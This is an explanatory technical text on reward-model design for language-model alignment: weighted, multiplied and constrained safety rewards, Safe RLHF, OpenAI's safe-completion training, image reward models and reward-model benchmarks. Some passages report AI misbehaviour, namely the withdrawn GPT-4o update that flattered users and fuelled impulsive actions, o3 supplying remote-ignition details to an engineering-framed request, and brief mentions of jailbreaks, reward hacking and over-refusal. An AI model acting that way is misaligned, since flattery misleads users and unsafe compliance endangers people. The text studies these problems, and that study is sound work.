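Rule Based Rewards and the constitution-derived rubric both add weighted scores, so a high score on another quality can make up for a low score on safety. Developers can also multiply the scores, set the reward to zero when safety is too low, or maximise helpfulness under a limit on harm.

### Sum, product, gate and constraint

Suppose two reward models score answers from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Answer A is detailed but mostly unsafe, B is safe but incomplete, and C is complete but has some questionable content. The sum below weights helpfulness at 0.8 and safety at 0.2, and the gate gives no reward to answers with a safety score below 0.7.

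| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0 |

The weighted sum gives A a higher score than B. Lowering the weight on helpfulness below two-thirds puts B ahead of A, but B beats C only if the weight falls below 0.44. With a weight that low, a flat refusal with a helpfulness of 0 and a safety of 1 would score at least 0.56.

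When the scores are multiplied, the same refusal gets a reward of zero, and B easily beats A. But C still beats B, so a very helpful answer can make up for a moderate safety problem. Squaring the safety score would put B ahead of C in this case, 0.50 to 0.36.

Multiplying scores also requires a meaningful zero, which ordinary Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. Adding 1 to every helpfulness score doesn't change the ranking under a weighted sum, but it changes the products to 1.5 for B and 1.2 for C, which reverses their order. Two negative scores would also multiply to a positive reward.

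A gate rules out A and C, but it treats safety scores of 0.7 and 1.0 as equally good. It also gives the policy nothing to learn from when every answer in a GRPO group fails.

A constraint instead applies to the policy's answers as a whole. Training maximizes helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit.

### Safe RLHF and the Lagrange multiplier

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language models. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when the team asked for one overall preference.

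The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness data trained a cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. Its loss includes the safety labels as well as the comparisons, so it learns to put harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. Zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, and the constraint can refer to it:

maximise average helpfulness score, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

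A larger d makes the limit stricter. To solve this problem, training uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on harm:

objective = average helpfulness score − λ × (average cost + d)

The training program adjusts λ as the policy changes. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, gives the update rule:

log of new λ = log of old λ + α × λ × (amount by which average cost exceeds the limit)

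Here α is a learning rate. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and average cost is 2 above the limit, λ rises to 1.22. If average cost then drops to 2 below the limit, λ falls to 0.96, and helpfulness regains relative weight.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. The share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the final model as more helpful. These gains can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because the researchers also collected new labels in each round and, from the second round, added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the previous model.

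The team tested the multiplier more directly by comparing it with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or safety but made the other worse. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF. However, once λ stops changing, Safe RLHF also maximises a weighted sum, so a finer search over fixed weights might have narrowed the gap. Its practical advantage is that developers choose a limit on harm, which is easier to interpret than a weight, and training finds the weight.

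The constraint applies only to the average cost, so nine answers with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of +8. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to meet the limit, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. The constraint also depends on the cost model's zero correctly separating safe answers from harmful ones. That model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two, and any harm it misses doesn't count towards the limit.

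Later methods change the constraint or the stage at which it applies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a constraint that holds with a chosen probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and makes the trade-off while the model generates its answer.

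### OpenAI's safe-completion training

OpenAI multiplied the helpfulness and safety rewards when training GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem with OpenAI's earlier method, refusal training, which taught a model to decide from the prompt whether to comply fully or refuse. Trained this way, o3 gave full specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information. Such requests are called dual-use because the answer could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose.

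Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, for which a reasoning model reads each prompt with the relevant safety policy and chooses one of three responses:

- a full answer, if the request is harmless;
- general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the topic;
- a refusal with a short reason and safe alternatives, if even partial help would be unsafe.

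A judge filters out unsafe examples. The new model then learns from the reasoning and the answers without seeing the policy in the prompt.

During reinforcement learning, two reward models read the prompt and the final answer, and each gives a score from 0 to 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and between 0 and 1 for borderline cases. No amount of helpfulness can make up for a score of 0.

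The helpfulness score is high if an answer is either directly or indirectly helpful. Direct helpfulness means doing what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness means serving the user's wellbeing and underlying goals, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. Without the indirect kind, every permitted response to a dangerous request would score close to zero, and a borderline answer like C would score higher. If a refusal with good alternatives has a helpfulness of 0.7, it scores 0.70, compared with 0.60 for C.

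Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two models with a setup similar to o4-mini's, an OpenAI reasoning model. The two had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other post-training data, but one received refusal training and the other safe-completion training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, although those two differ in many other ways. Each model wrote four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT user prompts, two-thirds of which were about illicit activity.

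A reasoning model classified the user's intent from the prompt, marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and graded the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

| User's intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher |
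| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher |

The controlled model did slightly worse than its refusal-trained counterpart on malicious requests about illicit activity. But its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful, and this difference was clearer in the released models. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, judges rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

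The large helpfulness gain on malicious requests partly reflects the grading scale. A bare refusal scores 1, safety education scores 2 and useful alternatives score 3, so the scale rewards the same behaviour as the training did. The judges for safety, helpfulness, intent and severity are all language models too, and may miss the same problems as the reward models.

The team therefore had people compare answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour, without showing them OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, reviewers considered 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. This is good evidence for the whole method but not for multiplying the two scores in particular, because the models also differed in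 their fine-tuning examples and the team didn't test a weighted sum of the same scores.

OpenAI has continued to use the approach. In December 2025, its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as GPT-5's. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on safe completions for users under 18 and for agents, and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) keeps both for GPT-6.1 Terra.

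### Reward models that read the safety policy

All these formulas need a safety score, but what counts as safe depends on the application. A violent scene may be fine in a tool for film writers and unacceptable in one for language learners. Developers have to retrain an ordinary reward model whenever the definition of safety changes.

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that reads the policy along with the conversation. This Configurable Safety Reward Model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, computes a score from the probabilities that its next token is "safe" or "unsafe". It doesn't write out reasoning, so it is fast enough to use during reinforcement learning.

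The team took existing labelled conversations and changed the policies attached to them. For each conversation, a reasoning model wrote one rule that would make the answer unsafe and another that would allow it. Adding or removing rules could change the correct label without new human work.

The team also wrote stricter and more lenient versions of the same rule, and trained the model to give an answer a lower safety score under the stricter one. Language models don't always write a stricter rule when asked, so the team tested each pair with a safety classifier. They kept a pair only if they could be confident that the strict version caught more than 95% of the answers that the lenient one caught. In a manual check of 100 of these pairs, the strict version was actually stricter in 85%.

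On CoSApien, a benchmark with policies for settings such as game development and film production, the model reached an F1 of 94.6%, compared with 86.9% for the best other model tested. Without the added rules, it reached 81.5%. However, the model partly falls back on common safety norms when the policy doesn't address something. With a strict policy, it marked 84.3% of answers that broke a particular rule as unsafe. Deleting the rule lowered that figure by only 12.5 percentage points, while replacing it with explicit permission lowered it by 70.8. A developer who wants to allow something should therefore say so in the policy.

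Jiang and colleagues then used safety × helpfulness as the reward for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy, training it separately for each of five settings. Using their own model as the safety scorer gave the best combined score in all five. In the film setting, the policy scored 0.81 for safety and 4.93 for helpfulness. With an ordinary Llama model as the safety scorer, the policy was safer (0.87) but much less helpful (3.49).

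The same thing happened in the other four settings with online reinforcement learning, so the improvement came from helpfulness, while safety got somewhat worse. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the context, and a developer with a strict legal requirement might reject it. The researchers didn't study reward hacking, and a policy could learn to exploit the wording of a rule. Changing a rule later would still require another reinforcement learning run, even though the reward model could stay the same.

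### Setting weights and scaling rewards automatically

A safety score may itself combine many rules, and choosing a weight for each by hand is slow. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, set the weights from the spread of each rule's ratings. They had Llama 3 70B rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules, such as preventing discrimination. They then measured the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is highest when a rule gives every possible score equally often. Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the answer people preferred, with a correlation of −0.96 in one dataset. ENCORE therefore gives them less weight:

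weight of a rule = e^(−its entropy ÷ 2) ÷ sum of e^(−entropy ÷ 2) over all rules

With two rules whose entropies are 0.5 and 1.5, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38. On the safety part of RewardBench, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 88.5% with entropy-based weights, 85.5% with equal weights, and 86.0% with weights chosen by a small trained network. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tests.

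Entropy measures how varied the ratings are, not whether they are right. A rule that correctly scores half the answers 0 and the other half 1 has the highest possible entropy for two scores. ENCORE would give more weight to a rule that scores every answer 1, which has zero entropy but can't distinguish better answers from worse ones. The correlation held for these ten rules, but developers would need labelled pairs to check it for their own rules, and they could use those pairs to fit the weights directly. Li and colleagues also tested the reward model without training a policy with it.

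DR-IRL changes how strongly the policy learns from each prompt. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained seven reward models, one per harm category, each from 1,000 example refusals. During GRPO, they multiplied each prompt's advantages by a coefficient. This coefficient grows as the policy's answer differs more from the example refusal, and also depends on the gap between the two responses' scores. All answers to a prompt get the same coefficient, so their ranking doesn't change.

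On StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), a Llama policy scored 0.892 with the category reward models and 0.936 with the coefficient added. Replacing the seven reward models with one lowered the score to 0.918 and saved about a sixth of the computing time. The coefficient improved a Qwen policy far more, from 0.596 to 0.880. This large gain is surprising because the adjustment is mild. For example, if an answer's difference from the example is 0.6 and the category average is 0.3, the first part of the coefficient is only 1.12.

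The results also provide little evidence about over-refusal. The training examples all end in refusals, and three of the four safety tests measure how often the policy refuses. Scores on mathematics and other general tests held up, but those tests don't contain safe requests that sound dangerous.

### User approval and the GPT-4o update

User approval is harder to combine with other scores because users sometimes approve of bad answers. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

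The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded in its early assessment that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but a small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer wins on the primary signal alone. If user approval receives 30% of the weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.68. Multiplying the two scores widens its lead to 0.54 against 0.32. Neither formula can fix a signal that rewards the wrong thing, so developers need a separate measure of sycophancy that they can penalise or limit.

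OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong.

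OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) to limit the damage. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a release even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health conversations. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to update ChatGPT's default model, and the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in such conversations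 by 65 to 80%.

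## Building reward models that take images

When a prompt contains an image, the reward model has to check the answer against both the image and the question. Vision-language models often write fluent answers that the image doesn't support, as *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) notes, especially when a question depends on fine visual detail. Developers usually build the reward model from another vision-language model, which may miss the same details as the policy.

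### How the image reaches the score

A network called a vision encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors. A small projection module converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them along with the question and the answer. A head then computes the score, as in a text-only reward model. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, built their reward models this way from InternVL2-8B, splitting each image into up to six parts so that the encoder could capture more detail. They froze the encoder and trained the rest, which takes less compute than training the whole model, but the reward model can't recover details that the encoder loses. *MSRL* (2026) uses the same general form for image generation, where the picture is the answer instead of part of the prompt.

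A wrong answer about an image can come from misreading the image or from faulty reasoning. Suppose a chart shows 40 umbrellas sold in May and 60 in June, and the policy answers that sales rose by 30. It may have misread the June bar as 70, or read both bars correctly and subtracted incorrectly. Developers can't tell from a single low score which ability to improve.

Labelling is also slower. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (Gulhane and Indurthi, 2025) points out that labellers have to judge how the text and the image fit together, which makes good data much more expensive to collect. In the *MM-RLHF* dataset (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an image question with a long answer took more than eight minutes to label on average, compared with a few seconds for each of Christiano and colleagues' video comparisons. The dataset has 9,575 of these questions, which comes to more than 1,270 hours of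 work.

### Early image preference datasets

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) collected 10,000 comparisons for $3,000 to train LLaVA-RLHF. They told crowdworkers to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations (claims that the image doesn't support) and to consider helpfulness only if the answers tied. The reward model started from the same kind of fine-tuned model as the policy, and it sometimes missed the policy's false claims. During PPO, the policy learned to write longer answers instead of more accurate ones.

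To fix this, the team gave the reward model extra text about each image, such as five captions written by people. A reward model that can't make out whether anyone is riding a motorcycle may find the answer in a caption. On a 96-question hallucination test, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 1.8 before reinforcement learning, 1.8 after training with an ordinary reward model, and 2.1 after training with the new method. The method also penalised long answers and wrong multiple-choice answers, so the captions may not explain the whole gain. Captions are also available only for images that someone has already described.

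In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators correct the faulty segments of an answer. The original and corrected answers form a preference pair that shows where the error was, unlike a choice between two unrelated answers. In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a fully automated process to build 100,788 safety preference pairs covering 53 subcategories of harm. Safety data needs to include the image because "How do I use this?" may be harmless with a photo of a bread maker and dangerous with a photo of a weapon.

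### MM-RLHF and critiques written by people

*MM-RLHF* returned to human labels on a larger scale. The team started with 10 million examples and grouped them by image similarity to select about 30,000 varied questions on images, videos and safety. They didn't remove similarly worded questions, because the right answer can depend on the image. Several strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the answers. Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranked the answers and explained their rankings. This produced more than 120,000 comparison pairs. When all the answers were poor, annotators wrote a correct one, and when all were equally good, they added deliberate errors to one.

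The reward model has two heads. One writes a critique of the answer, and the other reads the question, the answer and the critique and gives a score. Training adds two losses:

loss = −log(probability of the reference critique) + Bradley-Terry loss on the scores

The annotators' notes were accurate but short, so GPT-4o expanded them into reference critiques, with instructions not to add new claims. During training, the scoring head took these critiques as input because the model's own would have been unreliable at first.

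Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 170 held-out pairs from about 50 questions. A model with only a scoring head ranked every pair correctly for about half of the questions. Training it to write critiques raised this figure by 5% with the original notes and by 17% with the expanded ones. When the researchers gave the scoring head the human critiques of the test answers, accuracy reached about 90%, which suggests that writing a correct critique is harder than turning one into a score. With so few questions, each one changes the result by about two percentage points. The test also came from the same dataset as the training pairs, which favours this model over others.

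### BaseReward and the effect of text-only data

*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several designs on the same set of about 200,000 pairs, usually with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the base model. The table shows each design's accuracy on two benchmarks of image-related preference pairs.

| Design | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 75.6% | 64.5% |
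| Critique, then score | 62.8% | 63.9% |
| Judge that gives only a verdict | 73.1% | 69.3% |
| Judge that reasons, trained with reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 82.2% |

The critique design did worse here than in *MM-RLHF*, probably because GPT-4o wrote the reference critiques without human notes. The reasoning judge's lead on Multimodal RewardBench was largest in safety (99.6% against 42.9% for the scalar model) and coding (79.6% against 49.3%). The team nevertheless chose to develop the scalar model, because it takes much less compute to run during reinforcement learning and they expected more data to fix its weak areas.

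They replaced the usual single-layer head with two layers:

score = w · SiLU(W h), where SiLU(z) = z ÷ (1 + e^−z)

Here h is the hidden state at the last token, W is a learned matrix and w is a learned vector. SiLU applies to each number separately and lets the head compute more than a weighted sum. This head raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.2% to 76.5%. Heads with three, four and five layers scored 71.4%, 69.1% and 73.5%. The irregular pattern suggests chance differences between training runs may change accuracy by a few points, so developers should repeat the comparison on their own data. Dividing reward scores by the logarithm of answer length didn't help, and neither did a penalty that kept them near zero.

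The final training mixture contains 2.8 million pairs, about 2.3 million from three image datasets and about 570,000 from four text-only ones. The team had first trained a separate model on each dataset. On Multimodal RewardBench, the models trained only on text scored 68.5% to 71.4%, slightly better than the models trained on image data, which scored 65.3% to 69.8%. The base model could already interpret images, so it could learn general standards for a good answer from text pairs. But on the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench, the text-trained models scored only 57.6% to 62.6%, compared with 78.4% to 95.5% for the image-trained models. Text-only data is a useful supplement, but it doesn't teach a reward model to check claims against a picture.

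Adding image data didn't improve the scoring of text-only answers, and text-only language models trained on the same text pairs scored them better. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using a separate reward model for prompts without images. As a base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better than InternVL3-8B on image benchmarks but worse on text ones. Among Qwen models, accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 71.1% at 3 billion parameters to 79.8% at 7 billion, but only to 82.8% at 32 billion.

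BaseReward reached 82.2% on VL-RewardBench, about 10 points above the best earlier reward model in the comparison. On Multimodal RewardBench it scored 72.8%, below the reasoning judge's 82.2%, and its coding accuracy was 50.3%, no better than guessing. Its training mixture had no dedicated coding data.

The team also used BaseReward to train a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. BaseReward alone raised the policy's win rate on a conversation test from 48.4% to 54.0% but lowered its maths accuracy from 61.8% to 60.9%. A programmatic check alone lowered the win rate to 46.4% and raised maths accuracy to 63.1%. Combining the two gave a win rate of 54.0% and maths accuracy of 64.3%. The combined reward was 1 for an answer that matched the known solution and 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score) for any other, so a wrong answer with a BaseReward score of 3 would get 0.95. Gulhane and Indurthi's method avoids this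 by using only the programmatic check when an answer is checkable, and a learned score when it isn't.

### Predicting preferences without the image

A reward model can take an image as input and still learn to ignore it. *The Devil Is in the Details* shows this with three datasets. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V labelled answers from several models. POVID was made by inserting hallucinations into correct answers, and RLHF-V contains human corrections. Li and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset and tested it on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4% on new examples from the training dataset and 68.1% on the other two. The POVID model got every POVID test pair right, but only 47.8% of RLHF-V pairs, slightly worse than guessing.

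The researchers then removed the images from both training and testing. Accuracy on the training dataset's own test pairs fell by only 1.2 percentage points on average, so the text alone must contain strong clues about which answer won. When they trained models with images and removed the images only for testing, accuracy fell by just 2.8 points, which shows that these models had learned to use the text clues even though they had the images during training.

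In POVID, the inserted errors often added details irrelevant to the question, so a model could learn to mark down irrelevant detail without checking whether anything was true. Length was another clue, but the text-only models stayed accurate when the researchers balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. More data didn't help much either, since a model trained on 79,000 VLFeedback prompts did only slightly better on the other datasets than one trained on 3,000.

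To measure how much relying on text clues hurt accuracy, the team used a text-only copy of each reward model to divide the test pairs from other datasets into those the copy got right and those it got wrong. The models with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the copy got wrong than on the pairs it got right. Some of those pairs may simply be harder, but the size of the gap suggests that the scores depended mostly on text clues.

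The correction trains the two models side by side and gives each pair a weight, the shortcut-failure coefficient:

coefficient = text-only loss ÷ (text-only loss + loss with the image)

The program multiplies the image model's loss by this coefficient, which it treats as a fixed number when it updates the weights. Suppose the image model gives the preferred answer an 80% chance of winning in each of two pairs, so its loss on each is 0.22. In one pair, the rejected answer contains an odd, irrelevant detail, and the text-only copy gives the preferred answer a 95% chance. The copy's loss is 0.05, so the coefficient is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.22), or 0.19. In the other pair, the answers differ only in whether they place a cup on the left or the right. The text-only copy gives the preferred answer a 30% chance, so its loss is 1.20 and the coefficient is 0.84. The cup pair therefore counts about 4.5 times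 as much, although the image model did equally well on both.

This raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on the training dataset's own test pairs from 91.4% to 90.2%. It also helped in best-of-n sampling with 64 answers. On MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language models, answers chosen with the ordinary RLHF-V reward model scored 39.9, below the 43.4 without selection, while those chosen with the corrected model scored 44.5. Developers can discard the text-only copy after training, so scoring takes no more compute than before. However, mislabelled pairs may also gain weight, because the text-only copy is likely to get them wrong.

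### Choosing criteria for each question

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, present VL-MDR, a reward model that tries to separate errors of seeing from errors of reasoning without writing a critique. It has 21 possible criteria, such as object location, counting, common-sense reasoning and privacy. The model reads the image and question, selects the three most relevant criteria and gives them weights that add up to 1. It then scores the answer on each:

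reward = sum of (weight × score from 0 to 1) over the three criteria

For a question about where a red cup is, the weights might be 0.5 for location, 0.3 for the object's attributes and 0.2 for common-sense reasoning. An answer that scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 respectively gets a reward of 0.50, and the low location score points to a perception error.

The training data began as 414,000 pairs from seven existing datasets. Three large vision-language models chose the criteria for each pair and compared the answers. The team kept the 321,000 pairs on which all three models agreed with the original label. This filtering removes many labelling errors, but it may also remove pairs with visual details that current models miss.

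When both were trained on 200,000 pairs, a single-score model reached 64.6% on VL-RewardBench and VL-MDR reached 70.8%. Scoring all 21 criteria, instead of selecting some of them, gave 69.8%, so most of the gain came from having separate, labelled criteria. The full VL-MDR model reached 73.1%, well below BaseReward, which was trained on almost nine times as many pairs. VL-MDR took about half as much computing time as judges that write text.

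These results measure how often the model prefers the right answer, not whether it identifies the right kind of error. For 64.3% of the original pairs, the labels on all three criteria matched the overall verdict, so the labels often did little to help the model tell one kind of error from another. Developers who want to use the separate scores to diagnose errors should first test them on answers with known errors.

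### Learning from edited captions

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, train a reward model without any preference labels. They take a caption from the web, such as one describing two brown horses beside a red fence, and change a detail, for example by making the fence blue. The reward model learns to score the original above the edited version. Unlike POVID's inserted errors, a change of colour keeps the length and style the same, so the text gives few clues about which caption is the original. Some of their other edits shuffle clauses or add the end of another caption. A program built 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds.

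The base model, Qwen3-VL, stays frozen, and only a single-layer head learns:

score = w · (average hidden state over the answer's tokens)

The hidden states come from a layer before the last one in the network. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy by 5.8 points over using the last layer. The team chose the layer using a labelled benchmark, so that step still needs some human labels.

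With a 32-billion-parameter base, the model scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, and roughly matched GPT-4o on two other benchmarks. On one of those two, it scored 59.9%, while the same base model used as a judge scored 64.6%. In a test with 15,000 pairs and a frozen base, training on edited captions worked better than training on RLAIF-V, a dataset with AI labels. Training the whole network on RLAIF-V closed most of that gap and did better on some tasks.

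The heads also learned unintended length preferences from the edits. The 2-billion-parameter version, which tended to prefer shorter answers, scored 99.8% on the safety and bias part of Multimodal RewardBench. The 8-billion-parameter version, which tended to prefer longer ones, scored 18.7%. Neither score therefore measures an understanding of safety.

These heads didn't reduce hallucinations when they chose the best of 16 captions from a policy. The team then retrained a head on 3,462 program-labelled pairs of the policy's own correct and incorrect outputs. The captions it chose had a hallucination rate 5.1 percentage points lower than the policy's default captions, but its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two heads trained on edited captions. The same measure, which detects mentions of objects that aren't in the image, supplied both the training labels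 for captions and the test result. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the captions became more accurate in other ways, such as colour or position.

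## Testing a reward model before using it

A full reinforcement learning run is an expensive way to find out that a reward model is bad. Developers can find many faults earlier with cheaper tests:

1. accuracy on held-out preference pairs;
2. accuracy in each domain that the policy will train on;
3. whether rewording or reformatting an answer changes its score;
4. how far apart the scores are for one policy's answers to the same prompt;
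5. a short training run with the actual policy.

The held-out pairs should include answers from the policy itself. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model only on answers from other models. It ranked 76.2% of pairs from other models correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy it would train. The number of pairs also matters. With 500 pairs and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error is about 2 points, so a one-point lead is very weak evidence that one reward model is better than another.

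### RewardBench 2

The most widely reported public test for text is RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in 2025. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real chatbot users, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. In five of the domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

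The table gives results for the highest-scoring model in the paper, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro used as a judge.

| Domain | Prompts | What the right answer does | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3% | 61.9% |
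| Maths | 183 | Reaches the correct result | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as appropriate | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that the user asked | 98.4% | 80.5% |
| Ties | 102 | Matches one of several correct answers | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| Average | 1,865 | | 84.1% | 79.5% |

Ties uses questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer beats every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scored correct answers. A model that gives red 5, green 4 and brown 1 passes both parts. If it gives red 9, green 4 and brown 3, the order is still right, but red beats green by 5 points while green beats brown by only 1. The model then fails the second part, and a policy trained on those scores would learn to say "red" every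 time.

Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) gives the six domains equal weight on its public leaderboard, so the 160 instruction-following prompts count as much as the 495 focus prompts. The standard error for instruction following is about 4 points, so small differences there are unreliable. The average also hides differences in the domains a developer may care about most. In maths, for example, Gemini leads Skywork by 12 points, though it trails by 4.6 overall.

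In June 2026, *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still gave 84% as the top score. *Skill-RM* (2026), from the same month, lists a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with rubrics at 82.3%. The general-purpose judges in Malik and colleagues' table date from 2025, so current ones may well do better. Published averages don't always cover the same domains. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, leaves out Ties. Leaving Ties out of the averages in the original table would widen the lead of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version over the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM from 1.9 points to 4.9.

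### Rewording and style

A good reward model should give the same verdict when an answer is reworded without changing its meaning. *reWordBench* (2025) tests this by applying 28 transformations, including paraphrases and typos, to the original RewardBench. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reports that even minor edits cause large drops in accuracy. Some of the more naturalistic transformations may alter the meaning slightly, so not every changed verdict is a mistake.

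Developers can run the same test on their own pairs. They instruct a language model to paraphrase both answers without changing the meaning or style, and a program counts how often the reward model's preference reverses. If the meaning is unchanged, each reversal means that the reward model was wrong at least once.

RM-Bench tests style more directly. It has three versions of each right and wrong answer, from concise to detailed and heavily formatted, which gives nine pairs per prompt. In the hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists results for many reward models. Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter model, built on Gemma 2, scored 88.9% on the easy pairs and 42.1% on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. It also scored 75.3% on RewardBench 2, so a model with a respectable average can still have a strong preference for formatting.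 The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the table above scored 97.0% on the easy pairs and 86.5% on the hard ones.

### What a benchmark score predicts

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in use. They first tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 sampling. Tülu 3 8B SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its selected answers was 0.87. Factuality was the most predictive domain, and scores in the maths domain predicted performance in both maths and coding well. However, the 113 models ranged from weak to strong, which tends to raise a correlation, so the result doesn't show that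 the benchmark can separate two good models.

The second study used 17 of the team's reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave policies about as good as the DPO version, so a higher benchmark score within that range brought almost no benefit.

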